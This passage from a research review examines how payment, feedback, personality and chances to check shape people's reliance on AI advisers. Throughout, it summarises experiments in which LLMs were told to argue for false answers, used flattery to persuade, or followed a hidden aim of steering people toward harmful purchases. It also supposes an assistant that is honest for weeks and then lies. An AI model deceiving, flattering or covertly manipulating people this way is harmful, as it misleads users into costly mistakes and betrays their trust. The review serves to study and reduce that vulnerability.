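Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier work, including Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), for the view that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefits.

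Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the trade-off into a formula. It extends the checking model from the previous section. Suppose that a right answer earns g and a wrong one costs l. The AI is right with probability r, and a person who works on the problem is right with probability p' but spends effort worth k. Accepting the AI's answer earns rg − (1 − r)l on average, while working alone earns p'g − (1 − p')l − k. Accepting is at least as good a deal when

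r ≥ p' − k/(g + l)

If a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and avoiding the effort of answering alone is worth 2 cents, then k/(g + l) is 0.1. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone should then take the AI's answer as long as it is right at least 60% of the time. If the AI is right less than 70% of the time, they give up some accuracy to save effort, even though they know exactly how good the AI is. If the stakes rise to a dollar each way, the threshold rises to 69%, and this kind of over-reliance nearly disappears.

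However, people can only act on what they believe r to be. Someone who has a 35% chance of remembering Monica's car, and thinks the AI has a 75% chance of knowing it, will take the AI's answer however much money is at stake. If the AI is actually right 10% of the time, a larger bonus only increases what they lose by trusting it. The formula therefore suggests that paying people can get them to make more effort but can't, on its own, correct misplaced trust. It might do so indirectly, if higher stakes led people to reconsider how much the AI was likely to know, and something like this may have happened in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

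Holstein and colleagues also tested a different kind of payment, which rewards people for doing the work themselves. They gave 180 people 30 distorted photographs to sort into 16 categories within five minutes. Each picture came with an AI's label and a rating of the AI's confidence, and people could accept the label or classify the picture themselves. The AI did better than people on ten of the pictures, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the other ten.

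Everyone earned money for right answers. One group received 6 pence for each. A second group received 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to classify the picture themselves. A third group also received 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to pictures on which the AI was not confident.

| | 6p per right answer | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
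|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

The bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, but accuracy barely changed. One reason is that some people gamed the scheme by choosing to classify a picture themselves and then entering the label the AI had just shown them. Such answers were most common when the bonus covered every picture, at 45%, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. Some of these matches may have been honest agreement, but several participants said they had done it for the money.

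Holstein and colleagues report that the bonus for uncertain pictures significantly improved accuracy, but I doubt the evidence is that strong. The overall gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be well within what chance could produce. Even the 7-point gain on pictures where people do better is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The reported tests seem to give each person far too much weight. This problem hardly affects the finding that people accepted fewer labels, because that drop was so large.

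Bonuses can make people reject a wrong AI's label much more often while barely improving their answers. A researcher who recorded only how often people accepted the label would have concluded that the bonuses nearly solved the problem.

Making checking easier can also help. Jain and colleagues paid people by the hour to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Some worked alone, while others saw different parts of the output of an AI fact-checker. On difficult sentences where the fact-checker had reached the wrong verdict, people working alone were right 61.5% of the time. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse, while those who saw only its search results and quotations from the websites it had found did about as well (64.0%). When the fact-checker's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

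So people did better with the raw evidence than with the AI's case for a conclusion, for the same pay. In the formula, the quotations gave them a higher p' for the same effort. But in a later round of the research, when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference.

### Payment and arguments

No experiment yet appears to have randomly varied payment while an AI argued at length for wrong answers. Schoenegger and colleagues offered every quiz taker the bonus, Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave only a brief rationale unless people asked for more, and Marcoccia and colleagues' AI could not answer questions about its replies.

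Payment may not work the same way against an argument. In two of the film experiments, paid people protected themselves partly by not asking the AI, which is impossible in a quiz where every question comes with a chat. Quiz takers could still reject what they read, as people did when the film answers appeared automatically. But a persuader can reply to their doubts, and paid quiz takers may read those replies more carefully. The extra attention helps if the replies contain a claim they can check, but otherwise it may only expose them to more plausible falsehoods.

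An experiment to settle this would need the four groups described at the start of the report, with a persuader in place of a bare answer. In the invented quiz, payment cut the persuader's effect from 15 points to eight. Researchers would need about 1,450 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. With ten questions per person, each group would need around 150 people, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Liu and colleagues had more than 6,500 chats from the quiz with Claude, so an experiment on this scale is feasible.

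## How feedback changes trust in an AI adviser

An accuracy incentive gives people a reason to ignore an unreliable adviser, but they must first learn that it is unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues never gave the right answers to the participants they paid for accuracy, so those participants had little more reason to doubt the AI at the sixth film question than at the first. Shaw and Nave gave feedback only to people they also paid for accuracy, while Jones and colleagues varied feedback without paying anyone for it.

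### What four mistakes should teach

Suppose someone's past experience with AI assistants is equivalent to having seen eight right answers and two wrong ones, so they expect the next answer to be right 80% of the time. Each new answer they can check adds one to the count of right or wrong answers. This follows from Bayes' rule if their starting belief is a beta distribution. If they then see four wrong answers, their estimate falls to 8 out of 14, or 57%. Four right answers would instead raise it to 12 out of 14, or 86%. The errors move the estimate much further because the person mostly expected right answers.

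If the person never learns which answers were wrong, the estimate stays at 80%, whether the assistant has made four mistakes or forty.

After four observed errors, the estimate is still above 55%, so someone who is only 55% sure of their own answer should switch to the assistant's. It would take seven errors in a row to bring the estimate below 50%. The effect of errors also depends on how much experience the first estimate is based on. Four errors would lower it from 80% to 44% for someone who had first seen four right answers and one wrong one, but only to 77% for someone who had first seen 80 right and 20 wrong.

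On two-option questions, an AI assistant that is always wrong can be as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who realizes it is always wrong could get every question right by choosing the other answer.

A person who only counts errors reaches that conclusion slowly, because they treat each error as a slip by a fairly competent assistant. Suppose instead that the person starts with a 5% suspicion that somebody has told the assistant to argue for wrong answers every time. An ordinary assistant like the one in the example would make four errors in a row with a probability of 2/10 × 3/11 × 4/12 × 5/13, or 0.7%. After seeing four errors, the person should be 88% sure that the assistant is always wrong (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.007)). How much people learn from the same four mistakes therefore depends heavily on whether they have considered that the assistant might be deceiving them.

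### Five conversations with an adviser

In each of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first four conversations gave the adviser a track record and the fifth tested its influence. In the first experiment, an LLM (GPT-4.5) argued for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four conversations. Those conversations covered questions that the participant had answered with especially high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. The LLM argued for the participant's answer in two of them and against it in the other two, and always argued against it in the fifth conversation. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one minute.

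People in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The first three experiments used psychology students from a university's pool of research volunteers, and the fourth recruited people online and paid them a flat $11. Participants in all four experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers.

The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

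| Experiment and adviser | People | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: LLM | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
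| 4: Human | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 61% of people gave up their own answer for that of an assistant they had just seen fail four times. This was fairly reasonable, because they were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question. Their average confidence was 21 out of 100, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right if 0 means a pure guess, as the researchers assume. In the learning example, four errors lower the estimated chance that the assistant is right to 57%, so the two answers are nearly equally likely to be correct. Four right answers raise that estimate to 86%, at which point almost everyone should switch, and 95% did. The example also fits Experiment 2, where people got no feedback and about nine in ten switched whatever the assistant's record.

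The match is partly luck because the starting numbers are invented. The researchers also had no unaided group, and they estimate that about 40% of people might have switched by chance in Experiment 1.

People could have learned more from the four errors if they had suspected that the assistant was misleading them deliberately. Those whose assistant was never right noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

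### Feedback cuts both ways

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning feedback among 420 students. It also made persuasion harder by using a fifth question that the participant had already answered correctly and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. Participants' average confidence in their correct answers was 95.

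Feedback cut acceptance of the final falsehood from 48% to 21% when the LLM had never been right before, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the LLM had always been right. The gap between 38% and 48% in the groups without feedback could easily be chance. Averaged over the two kinds of record, acceptance was 44% with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback made people better at telling the two assistants apart but no harder to mislead overall, because the assistant with the good record also gave a false final answer. An AI system that gave honest advice for weeks and then lied about something important would be more dangerous to people who had checked its earlier answers.

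Earlier work on AI predictions also found that feedback can increase trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which people made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Learning the true outcomes made them revise their predictions further towards the AI's, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Information about how the model reached its predictions had a smaller and less reliable effect.

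In Experiment 3, feedback also showed people that their first answers had been wrong on two of four questions about which they had felt very sure. The assistant had answered all four correctly, so they had good reason to reconsider a fifth answer that felt just as certain. This may partly explain why two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer.

Jones and colleagues think people start with high trust in LLMs and can only lose it. Their comparisons of first and last conversations support this, since a perfect record produced no clear rise in compliance. The 29-point gap between the helpful assistants with and without feedback fits this view less well, because it suggests that people can also gain trust, at least when they are sure enough of their own answer to resist the advice at first.

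The one-line hints in Experiment 3 help to separate trust in the source from the effect of its arguments. Across all the groups, 17% of people followed a hint, compared with 42% after a conversation. When people got feedback, hints from an assistant with a good record worked better than hints from one with a bad record, and on the main measure the researchers found no sign that the record mattered more in conversation. People may simply have learned whether the assistant's answers were likely to be right, without forming any deeper bond with it. This explanation is less certain because on a second measure, the change in confidence, the record made about twice as much difference in conversation, a result that was only just significant.

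### Why a good record helped the LLM more than people

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time, including on questions where they had agreed with the adviser from the start. The gap was larger, at 83% to 50%, in first conversations where the person and the adviser disagreed, so GPT-5's advantage did not depend on its record in earlier conversations.

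In the fifth conversation, an LLM that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the same difference was six percentage points and could be due to chance. People appeared to learn from the LLMs' records but not from the humans', even though both kinds of adviser had been right equally often.

The human advisers may have gained less from a good record than the LLM did because they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, and many did not know why a true answer was right. When arguing for a true answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A person who gives the right answer for a silly reason looks lucky rather than knowledgeable. Expert human advisers might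 therefore gain as much as the LLM did, but the experiment did not include any.

### When the truth has an advantage

People could protect themselves without feedback if false arguments sounded worse than true ones. Jones and colleagues looked for this difference in 677 conversations where the LLM opposed the participant and its earlier record could not explain the result. The LLM persuaded participants 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

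The estimated advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 out of 100 to 17 points at 90. More confident people were much harder to mislead when their first answer was right, but only slightly harder to correct when it was wrong.

Only about one first answer in nine had this protection of being both confident and correct. Participants gave 21% of their first answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and 45% of those were wrong. True one-line hints were also no more persuasive than false ones, so people needed to hear the argument for a false answer before they could see what was wrong with it.

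Sometimes the LLM lost because it stopped arguing. It gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended the truth. One question was about when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and LLMs told to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time. When such conversations are excluded, the overall advantage of the truth is just short of statistically significant, but its link with confidence remains.

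Being right seemed to matter more to the persuasiveness of human advisers than to that of the LLM. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the LLM, though the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. The LLM may have been more persuasive when it was right because it argues better for answers its training favours, which are usually the true ones. If so, a model trained towards a falsehood might argue better for that falsehood.

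### Flattery

Jones and colleagues had another LLM label the contents of 3,563 conversations to find which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. When the adviser complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds of persuading them were about 1.55 times as high. For an LLM that would otherwise succeed 70% of the time, this would mean succeeding 78% of the time.

The LLM might have been praising people who had already begun to agree with it, so the researchers looked only at its first message and adjusted for features of what the participant had just written, such as whether they had disagreed. The odds were then 2.5 times as high. This makes it more likely that flattery works, but only an experiment that randomly assigned compliments could confirm this. Flattery is not essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of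 conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Misleading statements also went with success, but human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people can recognize a good adviser without learning the right answers. They showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which box had more. Four virtual advisers then gave their opinions, two of them right 80% of the time and two right 60% of the time. Over hundreds of rounds, the more accurate advisers influenced people more, even in the half of the sample that never got feedback.

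They could have done this by noticing who agreed with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser is independently right with probability b, they agree on a two-option question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 63% of rounds and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. But a person who is guessing, and so is right half the time, would agree with any adviser on half the rounds and could not learn from agreement how accurate the adviser is.

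The students in Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues answered 49% of their questions correctly. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people rely on the answers they are surest of, but even the students' very confident answers were right only 55% of the time. On those questions, an adviser who was always right would agree with them 55% of the time, and one who was always wrong would agree 45% of the time. Students would need a great many questions to notice the difference. The experiment removed even this clue, because every adviser agreed with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions.

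In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people try two advisers and then choose between them. When judging whether historical events happened before or after a given date, people chose the more accurate adviser 67% of the time if they had received feedback and 45% of the time if they had not. In another task, which involved judging dots, people chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time without feedback. They were better at judging dots than dates, and they tried each adviser for 60 rounds instead of 15. The more accurate adviser would have agreed with them about five more times than the less accurate one over 60 rounds, but less than one more time over 15.

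Using agreement as a guide is also risky, because some advisers agree with people's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung included an adviser who endorsed 83% of participants' wrong answers. Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right. With feedback, the ratings depended most on accuracy, though people still preferred advisers who agreed with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people's reliance on an AI model was similarly affected by how often it agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about. An AI system that tends to tell people what they already think could therefore gain a good deal of undeserved trust.

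Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people could judge advisers without feedback when the advice consisted of estimates of historical dates. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone with a rough idea of the period can recognise a poor adviser from a wildly wrong date. An adviser who answers only "true" or "false" can't be wrong by a wide margin, and an LLM can explain away an answer that sounds odd.

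People can also notice a bad answer without distrusting the adviser that gave it. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed the never-right LLM at least as often as the always-right one. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

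*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: a person's stated belief about an AI may not change, it may change too little, or it may change without affecting how much the person relies on the AI. Experiment 2 found something like the third failure, although participants received no feedback. They rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other two, but followed all three about equally. One remedy that *The Belief Update Gate* suggests testing is to show people a running total of an AI's successes and failures. This might help when belief changes too little, but it would do less for someone who already thinks the AI is unreliable and relies on it anyway.

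### From five conversations to months of use

Five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months with the same assistant, and could lead us to overestimate or underestimate its influence on regular users. Regular users see far more answers and have time to discover which subjects an assistant is bad at. Claude became less persuasive even over the ten questions of the quiz. But regular users also weigh each new error against much more past experience. In the learning example, four mistakes lowered trust in an assistant by 23 points for someone who had seen ten answers, but by only three points for someone who had seen a hundred.

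The feedback in the experiments was also unusually good. It was immediate and covered every question, and participants had no reason to doubt it. Someone who follows an assistant's advice about a diet or a job application may wait months for the result and never know whether the advice caused it.

The answers that people check may not be typical, either. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. If its user confirms one in ten of the right answers but discovers only one in fifty of the wrong ones, they will see 80 successes and four failures. They would conclude that the assistant is right about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and another thousand answers checked at the same rates would make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

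## Who is most easily persuaded, and where real stakes help

The results so far are mostly averages, and many individuals were far from them. Liu and colleagues report that compliance among quiz takers ranged from 10% to 100% with Claude and from 0% to 100% with human persuaders.

Some of that spread was luck, because each person answered only ten questions. Average compliance with Claude was 67.5%. Even if every quiz taker had been exactly that likely to give Claude's answer to each question, compliance would have had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 20 points, so luck could account for just over half of the variance. Compliance is also a poor measure of gullibility. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, so someone who knew every answer and ignored Claude would still have given Claude's answer about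 50% of the time.

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people's compliance rates had a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with the roughly 23 that luck alone would have produced. So people differed in how often they ended up with Claude's wrong answer, partly because some knew more to begin with.

### Trust, intelligence and enjoying thought

Shaw and Nave looked for traits associated with following a chatbot's wrong answers. Their participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

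The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each odds ratio here is the number that multiplies the odds when a trait rises by one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average person to someone who scores higher than 84% of people.

In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Greater trust was associated with higher odds of following them (odds ratio 3.47), and higher fluid intelligence with lower odds (odds ratio 0.23). Applied to the 80% rate, these ratios give about 93% for greater trust and 48% for higher fluid intelligence. These percentages are rough and probably exaggerate the differences, because the statistical model gives each person and puzzle a separate baseline.

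| Trait, one standard deviation higher | Study 1: following wrong answers | Study 2: following the chatbot | All studies: gap between right and wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 2.81 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.09 (unclear) | 0.69 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (unclear) | 0.84 (unclear) | 0.83 |

The last column shows how much each trait multiplied the effect of the chatbot's correctness on whether people answered correctly. "Unclear" means the result could easily be due to chance.

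Only trust had a clear effect in both studies. Study 2's analysis of fluid intelligence seems to have combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers, which may explain why the link disappeared. Participants with higher fluid intelligence might follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and the two effects would cancel out. All three links appeared in the pooled analysis, but it includes Study 1's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

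Fluid intelligence may also matter mainly because these were puzzles, and it might help much less with a question about Darwin's ship.

Jones and colleagues used the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire with ten parts, in their first three experiments. Within single experiments, scores were only weakly and inconsistently linked with persuasion. Across all three, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, one of the ten parts, were less likely to adopt it by the same amount. Need for cognition was the only part whose link with persuasion stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing all ten, and only for changes in confidence. The result for changed answers narrowly missed significance.

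These differences are small. Two people two standard deviations apart on the scale would differ by about eight points, while feedback on an adviser that was always wrong lowered acceptance of its final falsehood by 27 points.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident, but not detectably harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so we can't conclude much about real experts from these experiments.

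### Would training help?

Researchers can't assign people a personality at random, so these findings don't show that schools and employers should teach people to think harder and trust AI less. People who enjoy thinking may also have more education or more practice with chatbots, and either could explain why they are harder to persuade. If so, a course that made people enjoy thinking more wouldn't protect them.

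Another problem is that people in both sets of experiments filled in the questionnaires after the task. Someone who had just copied five answers from a chatbot might report trusting AI because they had copied them.

Even if trust does cause people to accept wrong answers, lowering it can lead them to reject right ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite research in which people with little trust in automation needlessly dismissed correct information. A useful course would teach people to tell good answers from bad ones. To test whether a course does this, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give people both right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that made people reject everything would appear to work.

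### A reason to care and a means of checking

The same person can be careful about one question and careless about another. In the checking model, people need both a reason to care about being right (b) and a way to improve their chances (a p' well above p) before they will check. Both vary widely across real decisions.

| Decision | Personal cost of a mistake | Ways to check | When the mistake shows |
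|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | The price, sometimes more | Reviews, rival shops | Days or weeks later |
| Investing savings | Possibly years of income | Fees are easy to look up, future returns are impossible | Years later, mixed with luck |
| Treating an illness | Possibly very high | A doctor, official guidance | Sometimes never, since many illnesses pass anyway |
| Voting | Almost nothing that one vote could have prevented | Public records, news | Perhaps never |
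| Keeping a belief that friends share | Usually small | Often easy, but unwelcome | Perhaps never |

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a voter gains almost nothing personally from finding out which candidate is better, because one vote almost never decides an election. Staying uninformed can therefore be a reasonable choice, which economists call rational ignorance.

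In the checking model, the voter's b is the value of a better government multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose the better candidate is worth $10,000 to the voter, the chance of deciding the election is one in ten million, and an evening's reading raises the chance of choosing the better candidate from 60% to 80%. The reading is then worth 0.02 cents. With a 20-cent bonus for a correct quiz answer, the same improvement in accuracy would be worth 4 cents, or 200 times as much.

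The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens, the same evening is worth $600 to the country. Many voters feel a duty to be informed, and some enjoy following politics. But nobody pays them for being right, and they never learn what harm a wrong belief did. Experiments without an accuracy incentive may therefore be more realistic for voting.

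Giving up a belief shared with friends or a political party may damage those relationships, which makes people harder to persuade when an AI argues against the belief. This risk offers no protection when an AI invents evidence for the belief, and Yazan and colleagues cite research that people tend not to check results that confirm what they already think. Small payments narrowed the partisan gaps in the surveys described earlier, but people rarely receive such payments in daily life.

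### Closer to real decisions

People ought to take most care over financial choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three scenarios, about either purchases or emotional problems such as personal conflicts. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options included a product that did not exist. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. Some had a neutral agent, and others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option.

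| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and psychological tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim. With either set of figures, the hidden aim added between 26 and 33 percentage points. Also giving the agent a list of established manipulation tactics did not lead to more harmful choices than the hidden aim alone.

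Most people did not notice the agent's hidden aim. Among those choosing purchases, 87% found the agent helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That share rose to 29% when the agent also used the tactics, so the tactics may have made its aim easier to notice.

Sabour and colleagues also found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the purchase scenarios. The links with unemployment and trust in AI were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

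The scenarios were hypothetical and nobody lost money by choosing badly, so it's unclear how much better people would do with their own money. The hypothetical setup also removed one of a shopper's best protections, which is searching for the product. A few minutes of searching should reveal that a product doesn't exist.

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) studied persuasion towards the truth. People discussed their most strongly held financial misconception with an LLM that tried to correct it, and also discussed a neutral statement with no correct answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, and the change lasted at least ten days. On average, people ended up roughly neutral about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

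People who knew less about finance changed their beliefs by 23 points more and tended to find the chatbot more credible. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would have been harder to mislead, but none of the chatbots was instructed to argue for a misconception.

A second study tested an LLM that had no instruction to correct anyone. People who discussed their misconception with it ended up no better informed than people who did an unrelated task. The misconception grew stronger by at least five points in 27.6% of them, compared with 10.8% of people who did the unrelated task. Writing down their own reasons for the belief, without an LLM, also strengthened some people's misconceptions, but only about half as often as discussing them with the LLM. The LLM agreed with some of the misconceptions on some occasions and rejected them on others. An assistant can therefore do harm just by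 treating a mistake as a reasonable view, even if it has no hidden aim.

These results are ratings of belief, so they don't show what people later did with their savings. But they cast doubt on the idea that high stakes are enough to keep beliefs accurate, because people held misconceptions about investing that can cost them money for decades. The losses build slowly and are hard to separate from luck, so people have trouble checking their beliefs even when they have a strong incentive to be right.

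Yazan and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people might follow an AI over expert advice and clear evidence, even when this has negative consequences for themselves and others. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

### Do people check when they can?

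The largest difference between the quiz and ordinary life is that Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who used a search engine or another AI. Outside the study, a person who doubts that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour can check in seconds.

Many people say they check AI answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what an LLM told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of participants said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. But on average, the same participants neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an AI's answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

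Such answers are unreliable, because people may describe what they think they ought to do. Yazan and colleagues recorded behaviour instead. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

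Over-reliance persisted even when people were free to check the chatbot's answers. Some checked no matter what it answered, and others trusted it by default. The decision depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. As a result, the most trusting people have no protection, and the most suspicious waste effort checking correct answers.

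Participants in this experiment earned £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they were right, so they had a means of checking but not much extra reason to use it. A bonus for accuracy might have led them to check more. Experiments most need to test the combination of an accuracy bonus and a means of checking.

Real patients, at least, should be motivated to answer medical questions correctly. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with or without a chatbot and could consult other sources. Searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with the chatbot and more likely to be right. But people with a chatbot checked other sources less than those without one and were less accurate overall.

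Checking doesn't always work, either. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people carried out four search tasks each, and verifying an answer had almost no correlation (0.03) with getting it right. With only 88 tasks, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. People may also check most when a question is difficult, which would hide some of the benefit. Yazan and colleagues found that people who used ordinary web search were not more accurate, while those who consulted a second AI were. They didn't assign anyone to a method, so the people who consulted a second AI may just have been better at using chatbots.

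Searching online can even make people worse at judging whether news is true. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online to evaluate news articles raised the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 18% to 22%. If a search for a false claim mostly turns up pages that repeat it, the person becomes more confident in the same wrong answer.

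### Warnings and second sources

General warnings are easy to give, and several of the experiments already included one. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Many people in both experiments still accepted false answers. The warnings may have helped a little, but neither experiment had a group without the warning for comparison.

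Telling people they are talking to an AI would probably protect them less than one might hope. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who talked to the LLM correctly identified it as one, and 69% of those people still adopted its answer in the final conversation. Only nine people thought it was human, too few for a useful comparison.

A warning about a particular answer is more promising, because people can see which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares several ways of displaying how unsure an LLM is. With one display, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the questions the LLM got wrong and 40% of those it got right. With another, they clicked on links 20% of the time when the LLM was wrong and 12% when it was right. Without any display, their checking had no detectable relation to whether the LLM was wrong.

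Displays of an AI's uncertainty help only when the AI is more uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. A system that invents a film detail may well be uncertain about it. But a system set up to deceive has no uncertainty to display when it has the right answer, and whoever set it up could switch the display off.

People can consult a second source without the persuader's cooperation. If a second AI gets 90% of the relevant questions right and makes its mistakes independently, comparing the two would expose nine out of ten of the first one's errors. If both learned from the same misleading material and the second repeats half of the first one's errors, the comparison would expose at most half. A second AI should therefore help most when the persuader argues for an arbitrary falsehood, as Claude did in the quiz, and least when the falsehood is a common misconception.

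### Too harsh a test, or too gentle

The quiz may well overstate how vulnerable people are. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 points, but 38% of people say they always check, and 51% say they check selectively. If those reports are true and every check succeeds, the people who always check would bring the average loss down to about nine points. If the selective checkers also check half the time, the loss would fall to between five and six points.

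Catching one falsehood may also protect people from the next. Quiz takers' overall compliance with Claude was 72.6% before they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and 60.5% afterward. Part of that gap may exist because the people who could catch Claude knew more. But people who can look things up have many more chances to catch an AI than those who must rely on memory.

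The opposite case is that the quiz favoured resistance. It offered a bonus for accuracy, warned people about their partner and gave them nothing else to attend to. Outside the quiz, people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, and they expect it to help. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 90% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, and nobody can check all of that. People who check selectively tend to do so when an answer seems odd, as several people in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* explained, and a competent deceiver would avoid sounding odd.

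Whether the quiz overstates or understates people's vulnerability to AI persuasion depends on the decision they face. The quiz probably overstates their vulnerability when they are making a purchase with clear specifications and independent reviews. It may understate their vulnerability when they are choosing a pension or voting, because the quiz takers had a bonus that depended on their answers, whereas a saver may not discover a mistake for twenty years and a voter may never discover one.
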